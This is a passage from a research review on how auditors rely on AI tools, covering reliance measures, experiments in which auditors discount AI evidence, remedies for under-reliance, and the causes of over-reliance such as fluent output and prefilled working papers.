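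The tool raised the auditor's accuracy from 70% to 78%, but the tool alone was right 80% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together do better than either alone, so this case would fail their test. This demanding standard leaves out the reasons for keeping a human in charge. A firm may accept slightly lower accuracy if a person can explain and defend each answer.

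Either measure can mislead on its own. Schemmer's team asked 200 people recruited online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice from an AI. When the advice came without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. People therefore switched to wrong advice in 28% of cases, almost as often as they switched to right advice. The team took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the participants may instead have been reluctant to change their minds.

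A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. They switched to right advice in 39% of cases and to wrong advice in 31%, so they were somewhat better than the first group at telling right advice from wrong. Their average trust in the AI was 4.4 out of 7, practically the same as the first group's, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown this difference.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two measures by dividing the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. The auditor in the table has a ratio of 2. In the hotel experiment, the ratio was about 1.05 without explanations and 1.27 with them. The ratio can't replace the two rates, because an auditor who switches to 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice also scores 2.

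One measure can improve while the other gets worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, meaning that people followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Measuring only relative AI reliance would have made these explanations look like an improvement.

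### Why experiments need first judgements and wrong outputs

The auditor in the table ended up agreeing with 11 of the tool's 20 wrong answers, but had already made eight of those mistakes alone, so the tool caused only three. The auditor also agreed with 69 of the tool's correct answers, but only 11 of those agreements were due to the tool. Without the auditor's first answers, a researcher would see only the totals, and the 11 wrong agreements would look like serious over-reliance.

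*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten judged it only by whether the final answer followed right or wrong advice, and another ten used the relative measures. Most of the studies did ask for a first answer, which Raees and Papangelis regard as standard practice. Twenty of the 22 used lay people, so the methods are far better tested on online volunteers than on professionals.

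Asking auditors for a first judgement can change the behaviour the researcher wants to observe. An auditor who has written down a figure has already thought about the problem, and may want to defend it. In a real audit, staff may see the tool's flag or estimate before forming any view. Researchers can avoid this problem by having a randomly chosen group work without the tool. If that group makes 8 mistakes on the 20 contracts the tool gets wrong, and the group with the tool makes 11, the tool has added three on balance. But researchers can't tell from this comparison which auditors the tool misled, or how many other mistakes it prevented.

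An experiment also has to include wrong outputs. If every output is right, an auditor who accepts them all without reading gets the same perfect score as one who checks each carefully. A good tool used on ordinary cases produces too few wrong outputs to tell the two apart reliably. A tool that is right 95% of the time would give an auditor one wrong output in 20 cases on average, and that case counts toward relative self-reliance only if the auditor's first answer was right.

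Schemmer's team avoided this problem by choosing the cases. Their AI was right on 86% of all reviews, but they selected 16 reviews, half of which it got wrong. This gave them many more wrong outputs to study, but participants saw a tool that was no better than chance. Those who noticed may have followed it less than they would have at its usual accuracy. An auditor who has seen 99 correct outputs may accept the hundredth more readily, so such experiments could understate over-reliance on an accurate tool.

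Researchers should analyse right and wrong outputs separately, because anything that makes people follow a mostly accurate tool more often will raise their overall score for appropriate reliance, even if they are no better at spotting the tool's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised this score by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

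Hardly any estimate is exactly right, so estimates need a different definition of a wrong output. For tasks where some wrong answers are better than others, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* uses one solution, which is to check whether following the advice would have improved the person's answer. Suppose the auditor first estimates the client's bad debts at $4 million, the tool estimates $10 million, and the debts eventually come to $8 million. The tool was wrong but closer than the auditor, so the auditor would have been right to move towards its estimate. This method works only if the outcome becomes known and was reasonably predictable at the time. If a customer suddenly went bankrupt after the audit, for example, a sensible estimate would look wrong.

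### Following up red flags

When a tool flags a transaction, researchers can record whether the auditor asks the client about it, obtains further documents or changes the audit plan. Experiments on red flags use such actions to see whether auditors pursue a warning sign or explain it away. These actions are closer to daily audit work than a numerical estimate is, and they show whether the auditor looked for evidence as well as what they concluded.

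A count of follow-ups doesn't measure their quality. One auditor might compare an invoice with the delivery note and the bank statement, while another accepts the client's first explanation, and both would be counted as following up the flag. Firms may also require staff to clear every flag, so a follow-up rate of 100% could reflect the rules more than the auditor's judgement. A low rate may be reasonable if the auditor has good reason to think that most flags are false.

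The greater weakness of follow-up rates is that they leave out omission errors, in which auditors miss misstatements that the tool didn't flag. To measure these errors, an experimenter has to include misstated items among the unflagged ones, give auditors some way to notice them, and record which auditors do.

### When high reliance is justified

Accepting nearly everything a tool produces is high reliance, but it is over-reliance only if the tool's accuracy, or the other evidence, doesn't justify it. Suppose 20 of a client's 1,000 transactions contain a misstatement, and a tool catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980.

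| | Misstated | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Two of the 933 items the tool passed are misstated, so if nothing else distinguishes the items, each has about a 0.21% chance of being misstated. If a missed misstatement costs $50,000, accepting a pass has an expected loss of about $107. A $200 check isn't worth making, even if it always finds the error, because it costs more than the expected loss it prevents. An auditor who accepts all 933 passes is therefore relying on the tool heavily but appropriately, even though two are wrong.

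If a miss costs $150,000, the expected loss per item rises to about $322, so the auditor should make the $200 check. Accepting the passes is now over-reliance, although the tool and the auditor's behaviour haven't changed. Checking all 933 items would cost $186,600 and prevent $300,000 in losses, compared with $100,000 in the first case.

In general, an auditor over-relies by accepting an output when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the cost of a check that would find the error. Most checks find only some errors, so the auditor should count only the loss that the check is expected to prevent. This rule also explains why auditors should treat flags and passes differently. About 27% of the flagged items are misstated, so dismissing a flag without checking the item carries an expected loss of more than $13,000, even at the lower cost per miss.

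The answer depends on the tool's accuracy. If it caught 80% of misstatements instead of 90%, four of the 935 items it passed would be misstated. The expected loss per pass would be $214 at the lower cost per miss, just enough to justify the check. A researcher who knows only that auditors accepted every pass therefore can't tell whether they relied too much. The auditors can't tell either, unless their firm has tested the tool on similar transactions.

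The tool's average accuracy is no longer a good guide once the auditor knows something about a particular item. Suppose a senior manager posted some of the passed entries by hand on the last day of the year, and one in 50 of these is misstated. Accepting one carries an expected loss of $1,000, and the auditor should check it whatever the tool's overall record. Schemmer and colleagues make a similar distinction between random errors, which nobody can recognise, and systematic errors, which have a pattern. If all errors are random, people do best to follow whichever is more accurate on average, themselves or the machine, but if errors have a pattern, they can do better by judging case by case.

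*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes the common definition of over-reliance, which considers only whether each output was right. By that definition, the auditor in the first case over-relied on two items. Counting such errors is useful for comparing tools or groups of auditors, but it is an unfair way to judge an individual auditor who had no reason to suspect those two items.

Researchers can calculate a tool's catch rate only if they know about the misstatements it missed, which they can ensure by planting errors. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) evaluates anomaly detectors on client ledgers from DATEV, a German accounting software provider, with five types of anomaly added by the researchers. According to the paper, results for these types measure audit risks only if auditors can match the types to the client's own risks. A tool may catch most planted errors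 but miss a fraud that a manager has designed to look ordinary.

### Time spent verifying

Software can record how long an auditor looks at an AI output and which documents they open before accepting it. These records can expose the most careless reliance. An auditor who approves a summary of a 40-page contract after eight seconds, without opening the contract, has almost certainly not checked the summary. The approval alone would not show this, because the summary may have been correct.

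Longer times are harder to interpret. An auditor may be checking carefully, struggling with the software or dealing with an interruption. Experts can verify some outputs quickly, and a good tool should shorten the work by linking each figure to its source. How long an auditor should spend also depends on the stakes. In the screening example, the same check was worthwhile only when the cost per miss was high enough.

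The material an auditor reads matters more than the time spent reading it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on the AI also tended to use its explanations more, whereas those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance. An auditor could spend 40 minutes reading a tool's explanation of its bad-debt estimate and learn only why the tool produced that figure. Ten minutes checking which customers have paid since the year end would be a better test of whether the estimate is right.

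Logs also miss checks made outside the software, such as a call to a warehouse or a question to a colleague. If auditors know their firm is monitoring their time, some may leave documents open without reading them.

### What usage logs can show

Most of the measures so far come from experiments, where researchers choose the cases and know the answers. Logs from software in daily use cover far more work under real deadlines, but they usually record what people did with an output and not whether the output was right.

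Counting how often people use AI is the least informative approach. *Generative AI and Accounting*, by Hallman, Kowaleski and colleagues, analysed more than 1.4 million prompts that 2,500 KPMG employees wrote over eight months. Nearly 90% of the employees used AI regularly, but the researchers classed only about 5% as highly sophisticated users. These users gave the model more detailed instructions, gave it complex tasks and refined its answers over several exchanges. The researchers concluded that frequency of use alone is a poor indicator of productivity.

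The number of prompts is probably a poor indicator of over-reliance too. Someone who sends ten prompts about a lease could be challenging the model's reading of it or handing over ten pieces of work without checking the results. Sophisticated users also asked the model to verify its own work, which may catch some mistakes but isn't independent evidence. McCombs School of Business' *Behaviors Behind High‑Impact AI Use* reports that the data came from KPMG's back-office operations, so they don't show how its auditors treat evidence about clients.

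When AI drafts text, a researcher can measure reliance by comparing the draft with the final version. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, did this in two experiments in which people planned events such as a staff retreat. They measured how similar each participant's plan was to the AI's, after deleting an important step from each AI plan. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step, which is an omission error. In the second experiment, with 300 people, seeing the advice also raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

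The similarity between an AI draft and the auditor's final version is a rough measure of reliance, because in audit work a small edit can matter more than a long one. Changing "the controls were effective" to "the controls were not effective" leaves the text almost identical but reverses the conclusion. An auditor might also rewrite every sentence of a draft and still keep its mistake. A log of edits is much more useful if someone marks which statements in the draft were wrong and whether the final version corrected them.

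The closest field evidence to auditing comes from bookkeeping. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied accountants at small and mid-sized firms whose software suggests how to classify each transaction and gives a confidence score. Their data covered hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 firms, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. Accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions even for uncertain transactions. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that junior staff were more likely to accept outputs flagged as uncertain, while senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence fell. The MIT Sloan article says only that better interpretation of the confidence scores may explain why experienced accountants gained more from the software.

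The logs suggest over-reliance by junior staff but are not enough to prove it. A category suggested with 55% confidence may still be the most likely one. If so, accepting it is sensible unless a quick look at the receipt would show the right category. Confidence scores can also be poor guides to accuracy. In *SenseAI* (2026), which collected 1,439 AI judgements of financial sentiment, human reviewers corrected those with 70% confidence about as often as those with 60%. If an accounting tool's scores were equally uninformative, accountants would be right to ignore them.

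Measuring only total use would also have hidden which tasks people used AI for. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes Choi and Xie's finding that more experienced accountants used AI more for categorising transactions but less for accruals, which record income and costs before the cash moves and need more judgement. The lower use for accruals could be well-judged reliance if the AI is worse at them, or under-reliance if it isn't.

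Choi and Xie also ran a pilot experiment in which randomly chosen participants received AI help and categorised accounts faster and more accurately than the others. So the help was useful overall, but some participants may still have accepted mistakes that they would not have made alone. To find out, researchers could have experts reclassify a random sample of transactions without seeing the AI's suggestions, and then compare how often accountants had changed the wrong suggestions and the right ones. Audit firms could do the same with their own logs, though experts would disagree about many audit judgements.

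## When auditors discount AI evidence

Experiments have found that auditors sometimes give sound evidence less weight because an AI system produced it. A misstatement can then stay in the accounts even though the audit firm's own tool detected it. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested for this by giving auditors the same evidence from either a human specialist or an AI system.

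### The loan-loss experiment

The participants were 170 audit seniors from Big Four firms, with about four years' experience on average. Each played an auditor in charge of auditing a fictional bank, Heartland National. The disputed figure was the bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans it doesn't expect to recover in full. If the property securing the loans is worth more, the bank can set aside less and report a higher profit.

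Property prices had risen quickly, so the bank and the audit firm agreed that many appraisals were out of date and too low. The audit firm updated them using three price indices, while the bank used only the two that gave the highest values. As a result, the bank might have overstated its earnings by $28 million. Its management was confident in its method and preferred not to make an adjustment.

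The researchers randomly assigned auditors to read that the audit firm's evidence came from either its in-house valuation specialists or Amadeus, its own AI system. The reports were identical, and the case materials described both sources as reasonably accurate and approved by the firm.

The researchers also varied how the bank updated its property values. In the more structured version, the bank applied monthly market data for each city and type of property. For example, it updated a September appraisal of an Indianapolis office by adding the market's rises of 0.8%, 0.7% and 0.8% over the next three months. In the less structured version, loan officers and credit analysts used their judgement, drawing on brokers' opinions, comparable sales and local trends. Management had equal room for bias in both versions, because even in the structured one, leaving out a single index could change the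 value of every property.

The auditors then proposed an adjustment. The table gives the average for each group.

| Source of the firm's evidence | Bank's method less structured | Bank's method more structured |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | $22.13 million (47 auditors) | $19.81 million (43 auditors) |
| AI system | $19.94 million (45 auditors) | $11.20 million (35 auditors) |

When the bank's method was more structured, auditors given AI evidence proposed adjustments averaging 40% of the possible $28 million, while those given a human specialist's evidence proposed 71%. When the method was less structured, the averages were 71% with AI evidence and 79% with a specialist's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

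The researchers propose that people weigh competing evidence against each other, and that a persuasive feature on one side counts for more when the other side's evidence comes from a machine. Auditors rated management's evidence more highly when its method was structured, whichever source contradicted it. But higher ratings were associated with clearly smaller adjustments only when the contrary evidence came from the AI. This part of the argument relies on correlations. If the researchers are right, a manager who wants to get a biased estimate past auditors would gain more from a structured calculation when the auditors' own evidence comes from AI.

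These figures are from the team's 2019 working paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*. The working paper describes management's process as more or less structured, while the 2022 article describes management's inputs as relatively objective or subjective. Market data and loan officers' opinions fit both descriptions, so the experiment can't show whether auditors responded to the structured process or to data they could verify. The article also puts more emphasis on the overall gap, concluding that auditors propose smaller adjustments when the evidence comes from AI, "particularly" when management's inputs are objective. The working paper found algorithm aversion only when the bank's process was structured.

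### How firm the result is

The working paper tests its results with p-values, which give the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Its main p-values are one-tailed, so they count only differences in the predicted direction and are half the size of the usual two-tailed values. A one-tailed test is reasonable if an effect in the opposite direction is implausible. But the paper mentions regulators' concern that auditors would rely too much on advanced technology, so auditors might well have proposed larger adjustments with AI evidence.

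Doubling the one-tailed p-values to make them two-tailed hardly affects the main finding. With the structured method, the gap of $8.61 million between human and AI evidence has a two-tailed p-value below 0.001. The evidence that the gap depends on the client's method (an interaction) is weaker. With the unstructured method, the gap is $2.19 million. The difference between the two gaps has a one-tailed p-value of 0.02 and a two-tailed value just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

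The interaction also depends on which auditors the researchers count. They received 199 complete responses from experienced seniors but excluded 29 people who gave a wrong answer about the source of the firm's evidence or about the bank's method. With all 199 included, the one-tailed p-value rises to 0.16, so the interaction could easily be due to chance. The researchers report no such problem for the overall gap between human and AI evidence.

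There is a good argument for the exclusions, since auditors who didn't notice how the bank made its estimate can't have responded to how structured the method was. But the researchers excluded 12 of the 47 auditors who saw AI evidence against a structured method, and only 3 of the 50 who saw human evidence against an unstructured one. Uneven exclusions can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. If the 12 excluded auditors had proposed $20 million on average, including them would have raised their group's mean from $11.2 million to about $13.4 million. That is still far below the mean for human evidence, but the interaction would be smaller.

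The evidence is therefore stronger that auditors discount AI evidence overall than that the discount depends on the client's method. *Trusting the Algorithm* (2025), a thesis that also varied the source of the evidence, again found smaller proposed adjustments when the evidence came from AI.

A smaller adjustment isn't necessarily a mistake, because nobody knows the correct allowance. But the bank had left out the index least favourable to it, which was a reason to take the contrary evidence seriously. Both groups also had the same evidence with the same stated accuracy. Unless auditors had good reason to doubt the firm's assurances about Amadeus more than its assurances about people, the group with AI evidence probably under-relied on it.

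### Auditors with more experience

Only 4% of the auditors in the loan-loss experiment had worked with AI on an audit, and excluding them did not change the results. The experiment therefore mostly measured how auditors react to a kind of evidence they had never used. Auditors in 2026 are much more likely to have worked with AI, so they may react differently.

More auditing experience doesn't seem to remove the discount. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, ran a similar experiment with 98 audit managers, who averaged about seven years' experience. When the specialist's report was brief, managers given AI evidence proposed adjustments about a third smaller than managers given human evidence did.

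Of the 98 managers, 18 had worked with AI systems, and Commerford and Holman found no sign that the pattern of results differed for them. But with only four or five of these managers in each of the four groups, the test could have detected only a very large difference.

Using AI could in principle make auditors discount its evidence more or less. They may become more comfortable with a tool with use, but they also see its mistakes, which can put them off it. The effect probably depends on what they learn from using it. An auditor who has compared the tool's past estimates with actual loan losses has a better basis for trust than one who has only used it often.

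### Explaining how the specialist reached its estimate

Commerford and Holman also tested a fuller explanation of the specialist's assumptions as a possible remedy. The managers audited a fictional insurer that had set aside $560 million for claims. The audit firm's specialist, either a human team or an AI system, estimated $588 million. The gap came mainly from different assumptions about how much people would drive after the pandemic, since more driving leads to more accidents. Management expected mobility to stay 16% below its historical level, while the specialist expected only 10%.

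Every manager received a report on the specialist's methods and assumptions. In two of the four groups, the report included an extra section on the specific factors behind the mobility forecast. The specialist's estimate was the same in every group.

| Source of the firm's evidence | Brief explanation | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | $19.20 million | $15.74 million |
| AI system | $12.76 million | $16.66 million |

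The gap between human and AI evidence was $6.44 million with the brief explanation and nearly disappeared with the fuller one. Commerford and Holman attribute this to how deeply people think. They suggest that managers with little information about the reasoning rely on a simple cue, such as whether the specialist is a person, but can judge the reasoning itself when they have more information.

However, the evidence that the fuller explanation increased reliance on the AI is weak. Adjustments based on AI evidence rose by $3.90 million, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.10, or about 0.20 two-tailed. The main test compares only the two groups with brief explanations (weights of 1 and −1, with 0 for the others), so it confirms the discount for AI evidence when explanations are brief but doesn't test whether more detail reduces it. The interaction does test this, and has a two-tailed p-value of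 about 0.09.

Nearly half of the narrowing also came from managers relying less on the human specialist. Averaged over both sources, managers proposed an adjustment of about $16 million with either explanation. If the specialist's figure was right, the fuller explanation led managers to treat the two sources more equally but didn't make the accounts more accurate overall.

The managers' other answers give some support to the idea that explanations work by changing opinions of the evidence. Those who read the fuller AI report agreed more with its assumptions, and managers who agreed more proposed larger adjustments. The human specialist's fuller report did not increase agreement. When both reports explained their assumptions fully, managers also considered the human specialist's more subjective than the AI's, although the content was the same. Perhaps detail makes an AI's estimate easier to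 understand but makes a person's look like a series of debatable choices.

In an actual audit, the managers could have asked the specialist for more information, so a short report might matter less if someone at the firm understands the AI well enough to answer their questions.

### Learning and fixed algorithms

Auditors may also discount AI because they think it can't adapt to unusual conditions. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, tested whether auditors rely more on a system that learns from new data than on one whose rules stay fixed. Auditors might rely more on the learning system because it can adjust when the economy changes, or on the fixed one because it behaves more predictably and is easier to document in the audit file.

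In the first of two experiments, 100 auditors examined an oil and gas company's patent for drilling technology. The company had reduced the patent's value by $13.2 million because competitors were developing rival technology. The audit firm's system, E-Val, forecast slower growth and suggested a further reduction of $10.5 million. Some auditors read that E-Val's algorithms could find new predictors and change the weight given to each, while others read that its algorithms stayed the same.

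The researchers varied measurement uncertainty, the difficulty of valuing something nobody can observe directly, by using four forecasts of natural gas prices. The forecasts were volatile and diverged in the high-uncertainty version and followed smoother paths in the low-uncertainty version, but the average price for each year was the same in both.

Auditors proposed larger adjustments with the learning system than with the fixed one only when prices were hard to predict. In that condition, the average adjustment was $6.59 million with the learning system and $4.97 million with the fixed one. When uncertainty was low, the averages were $5.74 million with the learning system and $6.73 million with the fixed one.

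The statistical evidence is again modest. The interaction has a one-tailed p-value of 0.04, or about 0.09 two-tailed, and the difference between the systems under high uncertainty has a two-tailed p-value of about 0.12. The analysis also adjusts for how closely each auditor had followed gas prices, because actual prices rose sharply during data collection in 2021.

A second experiment measured weight of advice instead of proposed adjustments and found the same pattern. The 145 participants had business degrees and were recruited online to play accounting managers. Each estimated the patent's value, received a figure from E-Val that was always 20% lower, and could then revise their estimate. When uncertainty was high, they gave more weight to the learning system. Their willingness to trust it rose with uncertainty, but the researchers found no evidence that a similar rise in trust increased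 reliance on the fixed system.

The research has since appeared in *The Accounting Review*. In Gies Business' *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025), Ulla concludes that how a firm describes its system can significantly affect how much people rely on it. This is useful to a firm whose auditors underestimate a good tool, but it also creates a risk. The experiments changed E-Val's description while keeping its estimate the same, so a firm could probably increase reliance by advertising a tool's ability to learn, even if the tool had drawn the wrong conclusions from recent data.

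The two experiments show which kind of algorithm people prefer. Neither included a human specialist, so they don't show whether auditors would still have given a person's evidence more weight than the learning system's.

### Letting auditors provide input

People may be more willing to use a system if they have some control over it. *Control Issues* (Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2024) examines how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI for estimates of fair value (what an asset would sell for). The study covers perceived control and locus of control, which is a person's general belief about whether their own actions or outside forces determine what happens to them.

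Auditors' input could improve an estimate, for example when an auditor knows that a patent's main customer is about to leave and the system's data don't yet show it. But input can also make the estimate less independent. If the auditor enters a growth rate taken from management, the result will tend to agree with management's figure, and the auditor may mistake this for separate confirmation. A firm could give auditors control and still guard against this problem by recording the system's estimate before and after their changes and asking them to justify any large difference.

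### When AI threatens an auditor's sense of competence

Auditors may also discount AI evidence because of how they see themselves. Audit firms increasingly praise and invest in digital skills, which many experienced auditors consider their weakest. *Coping with changing skill requirements* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Contemporary Accounting Research*, tested whether this makes these auditors defensive about advice that draws heavily on AI.

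The researchers ran two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. They visited audit firms and training events, and had participants work with pen and paper to prevent distractions (Moone, 2026, *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*). The auditors first ranked their professional skills, mostly putting analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom.

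In the first experiment, some auditors then wrote about the importance of their strongest skills and others about their weakest. They believed this was unrelated to the audit case that followed. In the case, management had estimated an asset's fair value using an aggressive discount rate, the annual rate that converts future cash into its value today. For example, a payment of $10 million due in five years is worth about $7.8 million today at a rate of 5%, but only about $6.2 million at 10%.

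A valuation specialist advised every auditor that management's rate was aggressive. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version, but the specialist relied heavily on AI in some versions and less in others. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave the advice less weight when the specialist had relied heavily on AI. They also thought the specialist was less competent and the advice worse. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice in this way.

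The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about what they had seen on their way to work. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) report in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* that auditors who wrote about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did. Sebastian Stirnkorb, one of the researchers, told Moone that the effects "came out really strong", though Moone's article doesn't give their size.

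The researchers suggest that many auditors already feel inadequate about AI, even when nobody asks them to write about their weaknesses. The neutral group's lower reliance fits this idea, but it would also fit if thinking about one's strengths could make people more receptive to advice, whether or not they had felt threatened before.

Unlike in the loan-loss experiment, the advice came from a human specialist who used AI, never directly from a machine. So auditors may discount a colleague's work because the colleague used AI, which matters as more specialists use it for at least part of their analysis.

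### Threat to identity or distrust of the output

Peecher and his co-authors argue that apparent algorithm aversion may be self-protection. On this view, auditors who built their careers on accounting knowledge take heavily AI-based advice as a sign that their expertise is becoming obsolete, and defend themselves by finding fault with the advice. The alternative explanation is that auditors doubt the output is right.

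The writing exercise is good evidence that self-image matters. It gave auditors no information about the AI or the quality of the specialist's work, yet it changed how heavily they weighed the advice. Because the researchers randomly assigned the exercise, differences in auditors' skills are unlikely to explain the result.

But besides threatening auditors, writing about being weak at data analytics may also have made them think about why they might miss an error in AI-based work. It is sensible to rely less on something one can't check. Writing about analytical strengths could have the opposite effect, by making auditors more confident that they can evaluate the advice.

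Researchers could separate these explanations by having some auditors write about a weakness unrelated to AI, such as public speaking. If any threat to their self-image makes auditors defensive, they should discount AI-reliant advice after this exercise too. If they discount it only after writing about digital skills, the cause could be either fear of becoming obsolete or reasonable doubt about their ability to check the AI's work. Giving auditors an easy way to check it would help distinguish the two, because this should remove the doubt but not the fear.

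Distrust seems to play a larger role in other experiments. In the loan-loss case, auditors were more worried about the AI system's expertise than about the human specialists'. The working paper concludes that this isn't the main reason for its findings, because the interaction remained significant in a one-tailed test after the researchers controlled for auditors' views of the source's expertise and objectivity. But these controls reduced the variation in proposed adjustments attributable to the source by about two-thirds, so doubts about expertise may account for much of the overall gap. The researchers asked about these doubts after the auditors had proposed their adjustments, though, so some auditors may have expressed them to justify their decisions.

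Identity threat also doesn't easily explain the patent experiment. A system that learns should threaten a professional's standing at least as much as one with fixed rules, but auditors relied more on the learning system when prices were uncertain. They seem to have judged the system by whether it could do the job. In the loan-loss and insurance cases, the AI replaced a valuation specialist. Both supplied expertise that the auditors lacked, and auditors already depend on such specialists, so the AI was a less obvious threat to their own role.

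The two explanations can both be true, since threatened auditors may come to distrust the output. The auditors who wrote about their weaknesses did rate the advice as worse. A questionnaire would record this as distrust, even if the cause was discomfort about their own skills. In that case, a firm might not change their minds just by giving them more facts about the tool.

Auditors can also discount AI evidence because they expect management to resist it. In the loan-loss experiment, they thought management would be harder to persuade with evidence from the AI than from a human specialist, although adjusting for this belief didn't change the paper's conclusions. Auditors have some grounds for the belief. Goizueta Business School's *The Use of AI in Financial Reporting* reports that financial managers' willingness to rely on AI in audit adjustments depends on whether their own company uses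 it.

### Remedies for under-reliance

Auditors who distrust a tool because they don't know how accurate it is may rely on it more if they are told. *Through the Looking Glass*, a doctoral dissertation (Watson, 2024), compared the effects of giving participants information about an AI tool's past performance and about how it works. Participants relied more on the tool when they knew its past performance. Information about how it works didn't significantly increase reliance, which Watson thinks was probably because the study had too little statistical power to detect an effect.

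When auditors feel threatened, Peecher and colleagues suggest helping them recognise that their existing skills are still valuable, alongside training in AI. They say that affirmation can't replace this training. According to Moone, one suggestion is to call the training "skill building" instead of "upskilling", which can imply that people lack expertise. However, the experiments only tested a writing exercise immediately before a single case. They didn't test a change of vocabulary or whether the effect lasts through a busy season.

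The bigger problem is that these experiments mostly treat higher reliance as the goal. In the loan-loss and discount-rate cases, the evidence gave auditors good reason to challenge management, so relying on it more was an improvement. But a remedy that makes auditors generally more receptive to AI will also make them accept more of its mistakes. Suppose auditors disagree with a tool in 100 cases, and a remedy raises the number in which they adopt the tool's answer from 40 to 70. If the tool is right in 90 of the 100 cases and the auditors can't tell which, they adopt 27 more right answers and three more wrong ones. If the tool is right in 50, they adopt 15 more of each.

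Performance records are more promising because they can lower trust as well as raise it. An auditor who learns that a tool's estimates have been poor for commercial property loans has a reason to rely on it less for those loans. A fuller explanation can also expose a mistake if it includes assumptions the auditor can check. But describing a system as capable of learning doesn't show whether its current estimate is right.

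Self-affirmation is harder to judge. If it removes defensiveness, auditors should become better at recognising both good and bad advice. If it only makes them more agreeable or confident, they will also follow bad advice more often. An experiment could test this by asking auditors to write about their strengths, giving some of them AI-reliant advice with a detectable flaw, such as a discount rate taken from the wrong industry, and counting how many reject it.

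Firms can start building performance records by keeping each AI estimate, the auditor's own judgement and the eventual outcome. For loan losses, the outcome isn't known until borrowers have repaid or defaulted, which can take years. By then the firm may have replaced the system, so it would also need to test each new version on old loans with known outcomes, using only the information available at the original audit.

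## When auditors accept AI outputs they should question

An auditor who trusts a good AI tool still has to notice when it is wrong. Accounting researchers have studied this problem less than they have studied auditors who discount AI evidence. There seems to be no published experiment measuring how often auditors catch wrong outputs from generative AI. The direct evidence on auditors mostly concerns other kinds of software, and one of the most informative experiments on experts who overlook AI errors was done with schoolteachers.

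### How over-reliance arises

Over-reliance can begin with a cue that the tool is competent, such as well-written text, the firm's approval, or a trainer's description of it as advanced. The cue makes the auditor think an output is less likely to be wrong, so they look less hard for contrary evidence. If the output is wrong, they act on it (a commission error) or fail to find what it left out (an omission error).

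Even an auditor who weighs costs and benefits sensibly can accept outputs they should question. Suppose a tool's estimates are wrong 5% of the time, an undetected error costs $10,000, and a $200 check catches 80% of errors. Each check prevents an expected loss of $400 (0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000), which is more than it costs. But if the auditor believes that only 1% of the estimates are wrong because the text is polished, the expected benefit seems to be $80, and the check no longer seems worth $200. Over 100 estimates, skipping the checks leaves an average of five errors in place instead of one.

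Fluent writing is a misleading cue because AI tools write well whether or not they are right. Unclear writing in a junior colleague's memo may alert the reviewer to a confused argument, but an AI draft rarely gives that warning. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* argues that traditional reviews guarded against human errors, such as misjudgements and wrong calculations, and don't address the risks of AI.

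The accountancy institute ICAEW asked several AI models to plan the audit of a fictional company and found their work polished but with serious gaps. ICAEW's *Testing Gen AI platforms* reports that the AI did not identify a new finance director and high turnover among finance staff as possible signs of weak controls. It also treated a long relationship with the auditor as a sign of lower risk. The models gave different answers on materiality and the significant risks, so an auditor using only one would not have known how much its answer depended on the choice of model.

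It is still uncertain whether fluency itself makes experts less careful. *Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes an experiment that would test this more directly, in which experts would receive the same AI analysis, with the same logical error, in more or less fluent language. The researchers have published the design but no results.

An auditor may also search less simply because the file already contains an answer. Many firms prefill this year's working papers with last year's choices, which stay unless somebody changes them. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects That Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* explains that this makes auditors' ratings less accurate for risks that have changed. Blank papers force auditors to choose, but firms probably prefer prefilled ones because they make the work more uniform. An AI draft could have a similar effect, since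 accepting it is much faster than replacing it.

People can search for less information when they use an AI tool and still give its output too little weight. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that participants made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, but overall responded to its predictions less than they should have, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. An auditor could similarly move only partway towards a tool's estimate and believe this was cautious, without having checked anything.

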